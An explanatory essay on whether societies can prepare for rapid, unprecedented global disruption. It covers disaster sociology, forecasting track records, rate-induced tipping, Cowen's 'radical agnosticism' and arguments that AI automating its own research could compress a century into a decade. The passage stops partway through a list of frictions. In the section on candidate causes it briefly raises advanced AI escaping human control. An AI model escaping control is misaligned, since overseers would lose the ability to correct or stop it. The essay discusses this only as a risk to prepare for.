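# Whether humanity can prepare for rapid global disruption that has no precedent

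## What counts as rapid global disruption, and what counts as preparation

Rapid global disruption is change that alters how most people in the world live, or how their governments rule them, within years rather than generations. The term covers welcome changes as well as disasters, so it would include both a nuclear war and a series of inventions that ended poverty but eliminated most existing jobs. This makes it broader than *global catastrophic risk*, which *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) uses for disasters that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale.

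People disagree about whether it is possible to prepare for such a change. Preparation usually comes from experience, as when a fire service gets good at fighting fires by doing it. Some writers argue that no living person, and perhaps no society, has been through a very fast global change, so nobody has the experience to plan from.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries, inventions and political movements of 1925 to 2025 all arriving in the ten years after 1925, with people walking on the moon by the middle of 1929. Whether anyone could have been ready for that decade depends on how it differs from ordinary upheaval and on what counts as being ready.

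### Four measures of a disruption

Four measures help to tell a rapid global disruption from a lesser one: the share of people it affects, its geographical reach, its speed and its novelty.

The share is the proportion of humanity whose life changes materially. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose scheme Liu and colleagues discuss, sorts risks by scope (how many people are at risk) and intensity (how badly each suffers). If we counted only the number of people affected, any event that mildly inconvenienced billions would qualify.

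Reach is how widely a disruption spreads across countries and regions. A disruption can affect a large share of people without having a wide reach. For example, a change could overturn the lives of a billion people in one country and leave everyone else able to send food, money and doctors. When the reach is global, nobody is left outside the disruption to help.

The speed of a disruption matters mainly relative to the response delay, which is the time from the first usable warning until a countermeasure takes effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A month is trivial in a change that takes thirty years, but in an epidemic that doubles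 every week, infections grow sixteenfold in four weeks.

A disruption is novel, or without precedent, if no past event was close enough in size, speed and reach to show how people and institutions would cope. Arnold Howitt and Herman "Dutch" Leonard, who study crisis leadership at Harvard, distinguish true crises from "routine" emergencies, as Tom LoBianco (2025) describes in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School. Most emergencies, including very large hurricanes and floods, are routine in their sense because organisations have faced them before and have trained, stocked equipment and reviewed their own performance. A true crisis is new in one of three ways. It may be a familiar event on an extreme scale, like the Los Angeles fires of early 2025. It may have no precedent at all, as with Covid-19, which officials at first mistook for a more familiar kind of outbreak. Or several emergencies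 may combine, as when an earthquake and tsunami set off the Fukushima nuclear disaster in Japan in 2011. In a crisis the usual tactics may fall short or do harm, so leaders have to improvise.

Novelty thus depends partly on the other measures, since an ordinary event becomes a new one when it grows large enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg point out in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that events with some unprecedented feature happen all the time, and that the great majority pose essentially no risk of human extinction. A high score on all four measures together would make a disruption hard to prepare for, and familiar upheavals tend to fall short on at least one.

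The 2008 financial crisis scores high on speed and fairly high on reach. By 2009 it had become a global recession, which the IMF, in *When National Cycles Coincide* (2016), defines as a fall in the world's real output per person together with a broad, synchronised decline in other measures of economic activity. Kose, Sugawara and Terrones (2020), in *Global Recessions*, found the 2009 recession by far the deepest and most synchronised of the four they identify over seven decades. About 65 percent of countries fell into recession, according to Financial Advisor's *Just how bad was the 2009 global recession*, and it was the only one of the four in which the world economy shrank.

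The crisis is a weaker example when judged by the share of humanity it disrupted. Most emerging and developing economies, where the large majority of people live, came through relatively well, and Kose and colleagues found that they recovered more strongly than after earlier global recessions. National averages hide many ruined households, but they suggest that life for most people went on much as before. The crisis was also not new in kind, since finance ministries could look back on the recessions of 1975, 1982 and 1991 and on the Great Depression.

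The internet spread too slowly to count as rapid disruption. In April 2016, some 25 years after the World Wide Web opened to the public, 42.8 percent of the world's people were online. By April 2026 the figure was 73.8 percent, according to DataReportal's *Share of internet users in the total population worldwide* (2026). That is a gain of about three percentage points a year. The change reached some trades, such as newspapers, much sooner than those figures imply, but schools, companies and legislatures had decades to respond.

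### The candidate causes

Writers who ask what could score high on all four measures tend to name the same few causes. In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risk over the next 30 years. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), produced in response, covers artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Four causes get most of the attention.

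- **Advanced AI.** Systems able to do the work of human researchers could speed up technology in general, and could also escape human control or give whoever controls them enormous power.
- **Engineered pandemics.** A pathogen that someone has altered to make it more dangerous could escape from a laboratory despite precautions, or a terrorist group could release it on purpose.
- **Nuclear war.** Governments could start one deliberately, or stumble into one through a technical fault or human error.
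- **Abrupt climate change.** Warming could push ice sheets, rainforests or ocean currents past tipping points, thresholds beyond which they shift quickly and often irreversibly into a new state.

The list is not fixed. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has chapters on ecological collapse and AI in military decision-making, but no separate chapter on pandemics. RAND found that the overall risk has been rising and will probably rise further in the coming decade, while the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay constant. If that is right, the increase comes from causes that people contribute to.

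### Single shocks and sustained acceleration

These causes differ in what happens afterwards. An asteroid strike is a single shock. The damage may be immense, but conditions then settle, perhaps at a much worse level, and survivors can assess their situation before it changes again. Under sustained acceleration, the next change arrives before people have absorbed the last. The compressed century that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is of this kind, and advanced AI is the main candidate for causing one. Acceleration is harder to prepare for than a single shock, although a large enough shock can do more harm than any acceleration.

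Part of the reason is that an unfinished recovery makes the next disaster worse. Liu and colleagues describe risk as the product of hazard (the external source of danger), vulnerability (the weaknesses that make people succumb to it) and exposure (how far the hazard and the weaknesses come into contact). Planners often treat the last two as constants. *Recovery under consecutive disasters* (Buijs, Sauer and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which one disaster raised both before the next arrived. In Nepal, buildings damaged by an earthquake in 2015 were far more vulnerable to flash floods in 2017, with damage in some cases up to 300 percent worse. In Haiti, people who lost their homes in the 2010 earthquake moved to areas prone to floods and landslides, and 33,000 of them were still living in camps when another major earthquake struck in 2021, followed days later by a tropical cyclone. Hurricanes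 Irma and Maria struck Puerto Rico two weeks apart in 2017. Irma left nearly a million people without power, and Maria then hit almost every municipality on the island.

Buijs and colleagues acknowledge that repeated disasters also sometimes prompt social learning and lasting improvement. But all of these cases were local, and outsiders could help.

A more general reason comes from the mathematics of systems under changing conditions. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) examines how a system can fail because conditions change too fast, usually without crossing any critical level. This differs from the usual picture of collapse, in which a system crosses a limit, such as a certain amount of warming or debt.

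They picture the state of the system as a ball resting in a well beside a hill. A change in outside conditions shifts the whole landscape sideways. If the landscape moves slowly, the ball rolls along with the bottom of the well. If it moves quickly, the hilltop passes beneath the ball before the ball can follow, and the ball rolls down the far side into another state, even though the well still exists.

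Ritchie and colleagues write the outside conditions as λ(*rt*), where *t* is time, λ describes the path that conditions follow, and *r* sets how fast they follow it. If *r* is multiplied by ten, conditions follow the same path to the same end point in a tenth of the time, as happens to the twentieth century in MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment. The danger exists only if the total shift is large enough to carry the hilltop past the ball's starting position. In that case, there is at least one critical rate above which the system tips instead of keeping up. In the simplest model that Ritchie and colleagues study, the critical rate falls as the total change grows.

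They find the same behaviour in models of a predator and its prey, large-scale ocean circulation and an electrical power grid. *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (2023) extends the idea to social systems, and *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites several studies in which ecosystems that withstand slow change shift abruptly under fast change. Governments are more complex than these models, which cannot show how much change per year a government can withstand. But the models do show that having adapted to equally large changes before is weak reassurance if those changes took ten times as long. If the pace keeps rising, having kept up so far is also poor evidence that a society can keep up next year.

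### Four kinds of preparation

"Preparing" can mean at least four things: preventing the event, slowing it down, making a specific plan for it, or building general capacity.

Prevention lowers the chance that the event happens. Searching for asteroids on a collision course with Earth is a first step toward prevention, because astronomers have to find an asteroid before anyone can deflect it.

Slowing a change means reducing its speed while accepting that it will happen. In the model above, this reduces *r* without changing the destination. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Slowing a change also differs from reversing it. Ritchie and colleagues show that a system can tip when conditions return to their starting point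 too quickly.

A specific plan prepares for one foreseen event, such as an influenza pandemic. It can work very well for that event but backfire if a different one occurs. Before 2010, Haiti's last major earthquake was in 1962, and its disaster planning concentrated on hurricanes. According to Buijs and colleagues, builders constructed concrete houses that could resist hurricanes but met no earthquake standard, although the seismic risk was known. In the 2010 earthquake, the heavy houses collapsed and made the disaster considerably worse.

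General capacity means staff, stocks, legal powers and skills that help in many different emergencies. LoBianco recounts how the official Juliette Kayyem coordinated about 50 federal agencies and the governors and local officials of five states during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. The State Department had to be involved in case oil washed ashore in Cuba. People who can do that are also useful in a flood or an epidemic. General capacity is the main source of resilience, which is the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover. But when an event has been foreseen, a good plan for that specific event usually works better than general capacity.

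These kinds of preparation can add to one another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide defences against extinction into three layers: prevention, response (stopping a catastrophe before it becomes global) and resilience, by which they mean that some people survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. A catastrophe must get through all three to cause extinction, so the chances of failure multiply. If each layer fails to stop one in ten of the threats that reach it, one threat in a thousand gets through all three, and halving any layer's failure rate halves the total. They therefore usually favour splitting the budget among all the layers. Their calculations concern extinction, a far narrower outcome than disruption, and most people who lived through a disruption would care a great deal about its effects short of extinction.

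Someone can think one kind of preparation is hopeless and another is worth funding. The economist Tyler Cowen takes this view in his blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He thinks that neither halting AI nor international cooperation to restrain it is a realistic prospect, which rules out preventing or slowing the change. Yet he supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. That work aims to prevent one bad result of AI's arrival rather than the arrival itself. So even if we cannot prepare for AI in the sense of stopping its arrival, we might be able to prepare for its worst effects.

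Cowen thinks that hardly anyone is ready to live through radical change and that nobody can foresee where it will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably bring change too fast for societies to learn by trial and error, so some preparation has to happen beforehand. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. With Rishi Bommasani, they now argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society, and that institutions need serious reform to cope.

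## The view that nobody is ready and nobody can foresee the outcome

Cowen claims that hardly anyone is ready for radical change and that nobody can tell where it will lead. Either claim could be true without the other, since people might cope well with a future they didn't foresee, or foresee it accurately and still cope badly. Disaster sociology offers evidence on the first claim, and research on forecasting offers evidence on the second.

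### Cowen's argument

In a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen argues that living Americans, apart from those who remember the Second World War or were drafted for Korea or Vietnam, have known only a world without truly radical technological change, in which US dominance over much of the globe kept them relatively safe. He calls this living in a bubble "outside of history". He contrasts it with "moving" history, such as the period after Gutenberg, when the printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions but also, he suggests, the Wars of Religion. He expects AI to bring radical technological change again, and thinks the wider peace is under strain too. In his view, most people cannot imagine living in moving history because they have never experienced it, and nearly all current reactions to AI, hopeful or gloomy, are ways of coping.

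Nobody at the start of the printing era or the fossil fuel era had much idea of what would follow. Cowen thinks people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but that no one is good at predicting the medium or long term. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity. He argues that thoughtful people become pessimists anyway because destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story in which everything ends is shorter and easier to tell than an account of how a transformed world would work. People who keep speculating will, in his view, drift towards the easier story whether or not it is true.

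Cowen argues against stopping AI development despite this uncertainty, because the present calm will end whatever anyone does about AI. The useful question, in his view, is whether people will gain anything from the disruption. AI promises large benefits, including help against other dangers, and might prolong American leadership. He concludes that society should "take the plunge" while researchers keep working on alignment, as engineers work to improve any technology.

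The rest of the argument does not fully support that conclusion. Even if the calm must end, a society may still have some choice over whether the change takes five years or twenty. The case for going ahead also depends on forecasts, since Cowen expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably. The philosopher Justin Weinberg points out in Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* that saying AI will very likely upend most people's lives is already a bold prediction.

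### Whether recent decades were static

Noah Smith, an economics writer who shares Cowen's enthusiasm for AI, rejects the premise that living people have seen no radical change. In Noahpinion's *How technology has changed the world since I was young*, he compares his life now with the world of 1990. Dating apps have overtaken friends and work as the main way couples meet. People now rarely get lost, which was a worry in every earlier society. About a third of Americans are online "almost constantly", and people can lose jobs over careless remarks they made as teenagers decades earlier. Smith thinks economists tend to miss such changes because they look for technological progress in productivity figures. People would not necessarily pay much for a new way of socialising, and they probably do not want constant surveillance.

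Smith quotes the opposing case from the economist Paul Krugman, who observed in 2011 that the people who owned his kitchen in 1957 had lived much as he did. But in 1918, a horse-drawn wagon brought ice for the icebox, and nearly half of Americans lived on farms, mostly without electricity. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had made a similar point in the essay *Future Shock* (1971). He thought technology had changed daily life drastically between 1890 and 1920 and much more slowly since about 1940, and that the stress of the late 1960s came from social, political and ideological change.

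Smith is probably right that Cowen overstates when he describes "an absence of truly radical technological change." Cowen's other constant held only in some places, as the wars in Syria and Ukraine show. But Smith's examples do little to show that people are ready for faster change, since people had thirty years to get used to smartphones and the internet and may not have been able to do it in three. Smith himself says he barely notices the difference from one year to the next and is stunned only when he compares across three decades.

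### Toffler's theory of future shock

The idea that people can take only so much change is much older than the current debate. The journalist Alvin Toffler introduced the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article. According to Kirkus Reviews, he then spent five years visiting people and places concerned with change and coping with it. His book *Future Shock*, published in 1970, became a worldwide best seller.

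Toffler modelled the idea on culture shock, the confusion travellers feel in a country where familiar signals no longer work, so that "yes" may mean no and laughter may mean anger. Random House's extract from *Future Shock* describes future shock as a much more serious malady, caused by the "premature arrival of the future". Travellers can go home, but people whose own society has changed have nowhere to return to. Toffler argued that there are "discoverable limits" to how much change a person can absorb. Beyond them, the body's adaptive systems and the person's ability to make decisions become overloaded, and the results include anxiety, hostility, depression and apathy.

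Toffler's *Future Shock* rested largely on reporting, but it also drew on medicine. Its section on limits opens with a discussion of life change and illness. According to Time magazine, Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe measured life change by asking 5,000 people how much readjustment various events required and turning the answers into points. The death of a spouse counts 100, divorce 73, marriage 50 and Christmas 12. Holmes then studied 88 young doctors and found that those with 300 points or more had a 70 percent chance of ulcers, psychiatric disturbances, broken bones or other health problems within two years.

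This is weak evidence for such a broad thesis. The sample was small, and the events were personal ones, such as marriage and the death of a spouse, which also happened in societies where technology hardly changed for centuries. The finding suggests that many personal upheavals at once can be bad for health, but it does not show how quickly a society can change before its members stop coping. In *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), from APF Compass, a publication for professional futurists, one futurist judged that people had turned out more adaptable and resilient than Toffler forecast, though he thought a compelling case could be made for either side.

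### How people behave in disasters

Disasters are a harder test of how people cope with change, because they remove familiar surroundings within hours. Wilson (2019), in *Back to the ‘Future Shock’*, lists confusion, anxiety, irritability and apathy among the effects of overstimulation in survivors of wars, earthquakes and floods. Cowen expects rapid historical change to "panic many of us".

Sociologists have looked for panic for decades and found little of it. In *The Sociology of Panic* (2001), E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center (now at the University of Delaware), gives the word two main meanings. One is extreme and groundless fear, and the other is flight in which people abandon even their strongest obligations, as when parents leave young children behind. He reports that most scholars consider panic rare on any definition, and that it is brief when it happens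 and usually involves only a handful of people. Panic also doesn't simply reflect how hopeless a situation is. Sailors in a sunken submarine tend not to panic, because flight requires some hope of escape.

In *Panic* (2002), the sociologist Lee Clarke describes how people behaved in several disasters. When the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky caught fire in 1977, about 1,200 people were in a room with three exits. One exit led towards the fire, so people queued at the other two, and 165 died. Some screamed, pushed or climbed over tables as the flames came in, but they did not attack those in front of them or shove weaker people aside. Clarke blames the layout of the building, and thinks more people would have lived if they had felt alarmed sooner. When an airliner crashed and burned at Little Rock in 1999, passengers who could barely breathe forced open an exit together and left in single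 file. At the World Trade Center in 2001, almost everyone below the impact floors got out alive.

Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there is no statistic for how often crowds panic. But Quarantelli told him that he would struggle to find more than a few marginal cases of panic in nearly 700 field studies.

Reports of panic are also unreliable. Quarantelli recounts a Swedish case in which a radio station broadcast a fictional news programme about an accident at a nuclear plant, and other media soon reported that terrified people were fleeing. When Karl Erik Rosengren and colleagues surveyed the audience, they found that fewer than 10 percent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 percent had done anything in response, and nobody had fled.

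Clarke argues that people behave well in disasters because they keep following the rules of ordinary life, which include helping whoever is next to them. Mawson (2005) adds that people who do flee tend to head for what is familiar, even when it is not safe. Officials often expect people to behave much worse. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the utility's representatives withheld how serious the accident was from the public, and even from government officials, to avoid causing panic. Rebecca Solnit later brought this research on disaster behavior to a wide readership in *A Paradise Built in Hell* (2009).

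These findings are strong evidence against the idea that a population will panic. They are weaker evidence about the slower disorientation that interested Toffler, since someone can leave a burning building calmly and still be depressed a year later. They are also limited in scale, because nearly all the cases are local and help came from outside.

Quarantelli took up that problem after Hurricane Katrina in *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council. In an ordinary disaster, most of the community survives intact. The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 destroyed less than 2 percent of the housing, and people who lost their homes moved in with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo ruined or badly damaged more than 90 percent of the homes on St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands, so people often had no friends or relatives who could take them in. Katrina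 flooded 80 percent of New Orleans and disabled many of the agencies meant to respond. Small towns in Mississippi got none of the help they would normally have sought from New Orleans.

Even then, Quarantelli found that individuals behaved much as they do in smaller disasters. Looting occurred, which is unusual, but helpful behaviour was far more common. Larger social units had more trouble. Organisations assessed the situation more slowly, passed each other worse information and found it harder to coordinate. If that pattern holds at a global scale, governments, hospitals and supply networks are more likely to fail than ordinary people are to lose their self-control.

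Local disasters cannot show what happens when no place is left unaffected. Another difference, which may matter even more for a continuing change such as the one Cowen expects from AI, is that survivors of local disasters know what they are trying to restore. Clarke notes that they work together to return their surroundings and their culture to "recognizable shapes". Under sustained acceleration, there may be no former state to restore, and the everyday rules that guide people through a fire may themselves be changing.

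### The record of long-range forecasts

The claim that nobody can foresee the outcome draws much of its authority from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on thousands of predictions by political experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) clarifies what the book found. The experts struggled to beat outsiders to their field, or simple extrapolation from past frequencies, and their accuracy fell as they predicted further ahead. But they did better than random guessing, although readers often remember the book as proof that they did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The book also contained no data that could show whether forecasting beyond five years was futile.

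Evidence from other sources is surprisingly poor. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, looked for the track record of forecasts at least ten years ahead. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that very little can be learned from past exercises. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50 percent confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90. Often there is also no baseline to show whether the questions were easy.

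Some of the precise forecasts in his sample were good. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual level was about 370. But both quantities had been rising steadily for years, so these successes are little evidence that people can foresee a break in a trend.

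Reviews that scored large collections of old predictions have not resolved the matter, because vague questions and missing baselines allow both favorable and unfavorable readings. Shannon Fye and colleagues concluded in 2013 that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guessing, but Muehlhauser finds their model of a random guess unconvincing. Holden Karnofsky took a more favorable view in his 2022 essay "The track record of futurists seems … fine", listed in the EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting*.

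The best test so far comes from questions that Tetlock put to forecasters in 1988 and 1997 and could score in 2022. He asked how likely particular countries were to openly become nuclear powers, or particular borders were to change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly and have known causes, which would give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

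Each answer received a Brier score, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the forecaster's probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 across the three time spans and well-educated generalists averaged 0.057. When specialists gave a country a better than even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for generalists. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy fell two and a half times as fast over time as it did on nuclear weapons. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well forecasters separated the countries that went nuclear from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Even 25 years ahead, specialists scored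 0.97 and generalists 0.89.

This disproves the claim that nobody can predict anything 25 years out, but it doesn't show much more than that. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they made success more likely by asking easy questions about a placid period.

In 1997 the specialists on nuclear proliferation put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. The specialists scored better because no war broke out, but they would have scored worse if one had. A good forecasting record from a period without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that someone can foresee one.

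The social effects of radical technologies are also harder to foresee than the devices themselves. Weinberg discusses a 1950 article in *Popular Mechanics* about life in the year 2000. The article described something like video calls. It also described "the housewife of 2000" cleaning her waterproof living room with a hose, with no suggestion that by then it would seem odd to assume that cleaning was a housewife's job. Cowen makes a similar point about the printing press, and on this point he seems to be right.

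Forecasts about AI are in a worse state than forecasts about borders. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking forecasters' calibration. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two milestones sound similar. Discussion does not reliably produce agreement, either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and skilled generalist forecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists began more pessimistic, especially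 about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, so their errors are weaker support for agnosticism than they appear. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over the previous five years. Someone who doubts all such dates should take seriously the chance that there is less time than the median forecast implies.

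### What follows from not knowing

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agrees that the future of AI is very uncertain but doesn't find this reassuring. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, and argues that people would not relax just because they couldn't predict what it would do.

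Alexander tries three ways to repair Cowen's argument. First, Cowen may be relying on a base rate, since no invention has yet killed everybody. But one could equally count the times that a more intelligent human species arose and its predecessor disappeared, and Cowen's post doesn't show which count is right. Second, extinction may be only one of a hundred possibilities, and so have a 1 percent chance. That works only if all hundred are equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by adding harmless scenarios to the list. Third, the probability of a danger may count as zero until someone proves the danger is real. In response, Alexander recalls doctors who said early in 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

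Alexander's own rule is less secure. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance, but the result then depends on how the statement is worded, which is much the same fault he finds in counting scenarios. "AI will cause extinction" and "AI will cause extinction before 2050" cannot both get 50 percent unless extinction after 2050 is impossible. Alexander does not use the rule for his own estimate of 33 percent, which he says comes from long thought about the question.

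He is also a little unfair to Cowen, who does more than infer safety from ignorance. Cowen's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that the calm will end anyway. Cowen also warns that stories of doom are easy to tell, which is a fair reason to distrust a long list of them but not to think doom improbable, since how easily people can describe an outcome doesn't determine how likely it is. Agnosticism applied evenly would weaken confidence in the benefits of AI as much as in its dangers.

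Cowen's argument is weaker when he moves from saying that nobody can predict the outcome to saying that nobody is ready. Tetlock and colleagues offer a comparison with structural engineers, who cannot say when a particular house will slide down its hill but can say how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations, which is enough to decide where to build. If an event has a probability *f* each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>. At 1 percent a year, that comes to 63.4 percent over a century, so someone who has no idea which year it will happen still has good reason to prepare. Most forecasters in Tetlock's study who saw some risk in the first five years raised their estimates for later years by less than this formula requires.

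Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners already work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. Cowen similarly pays for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems safer, while insisting that nobody knows what those systems will do to the world.

Preparing for a range of outcomes helps only if the range includes something close to what happens, and people have been worst at listing in advance the long-run social effects of a new technology. Cowen's agnosticism seems right for those effects, and societies will have to notice problems as they appear and correct them. Whether they can depends on how long a problem remains fixable after they notice it.

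## The view that waiting to learn from experience will be too late

Correcting problems as they appear works only if somebody is left to correct them. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that some disasters would leave no survivors, so people have to act before the first one happens.

Bostrom points out that people learned to deal with danger from hazards they met many times, such as wild animals, poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes, influenza and wars. These were terrible for the victims, but others survived and adjusted. He calls this the reactive approach, in which people "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience". It fails when the first mistake leaves no chance to recover and learn. Institutions and moral norms that grew out of ordinary risks may not suit such a disaster either, and people may struggle to take seriously something that has never happened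 to their species. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody could safely have found out by setting off a bomb and watching.

This argument applies to only some rapid global disruptions. Bostrom separates terminal risks, which destroy their victims or cripple them irreversibly, from endurable ones, which people can recover from or live with. An existential risk is both terminal and global, meaning it would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would probably qualify. A major recession, a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could eventually recover. Covid-19 was endurable in this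 sense, as are most of the disruptions people worry about, so humanity can in principle still learn to handle them by trial and error.

Experience is somewhat useful even for existential risks, since strikes by small meteors help scientists estimate the risk from large ones. Foresight also does not guarantee action. Bostrom notes that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though people had predicted it.

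### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mainly argues that a disruption can move too fast for people to learn from it, even if they survive. This extends the case for early preparation to many disruptions that would not cause extinction.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, where everything from 1925 to 2025 happens in ten years, the Second World War breaks out and ends with the atom bomb within about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer whose captain wrongly believes that war has begun, has less than an hour to talk him out of launching a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the actual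 negotiations, wrote that if he and the others had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

These figures alone do not show that speed is dangerous. If every process ran ten times faster, including human thinking, talking and voting, Kennedy's 20 minutes would feel to him like 200, and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, and their argument depends on the premise that technology speeds up while human decisions do not.

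They offer a second thought experiment to show what that would be like. Technology advances as it did between 1925 and 2025, but people are awake for only a tenth of their normal time. Someone who normally sleeps a little over seven hours a day would have about 100 waking minutes, instead of 1,000, to follow the news, consult others and make all the day's decisions. Big mistakes would become more likely, even though nobody had become less intelligent.

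The waking-day version is the better guide, because the missile crisis would not necessarily shrink to 31 hours if people did not speed up too. It lasted 13 days largely because leaders on both sides needed time to decide. Fast technology puts people under pressure only when something keeps spreading or acting while they think, such as a virus or a rival's automated weapons. An invention that stays in the laboratory does not create this pressure, which is why those who expect AI to spread slowly doubt the premise.

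MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some sciences to accelerate more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could speed up a great deal because researchers can work by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development would speed up less because they need slow or expensive experiments. A fast-moving field could therefore create a danger well before a slower field develops the remedy.

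### How AI could speed up its own development

The compressed century is a thought experiment, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring it about by joining the research workforce. The number of human researchers grows by at most about 4 percent a year. When they wrote in 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the number of AI workers of a given ability grow 25-fold a year.

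Rapid growth in AI research hardly affects the world's total research while AI does little of it. But if people and AI systems each contribute one unit of research this year, and next year people contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, the total grows thirteenfold instead of by 4 percent.

Thirteen times as much research would produce fewer than thirteen times as many discoveries. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, is mainly about how many it would produce. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. As AI systems take over research tasks, they enlarge the effective workforce, which then builds better systems that enlarge it again.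 The paper concentrates on software because a company can use an improved program almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

The first half of this loop is already under way. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

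Chan and colleagues also estimate how large the automated workforce could become. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models produce) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They assume that AI reaches the level of expert researchers without costing more to run than it does today.

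Many technologies have helped to improve themselves without setting off runaway progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, an office photocopier released in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library and presumably helped Xerox's own staff design the next photocopier a little sooner, but the effect died out almost immediately. Chan and colleagues describe four frictions that could make AI's feedback loop die out too.

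- **Diminishing returns.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and additional researchers may duplicate one another's work.
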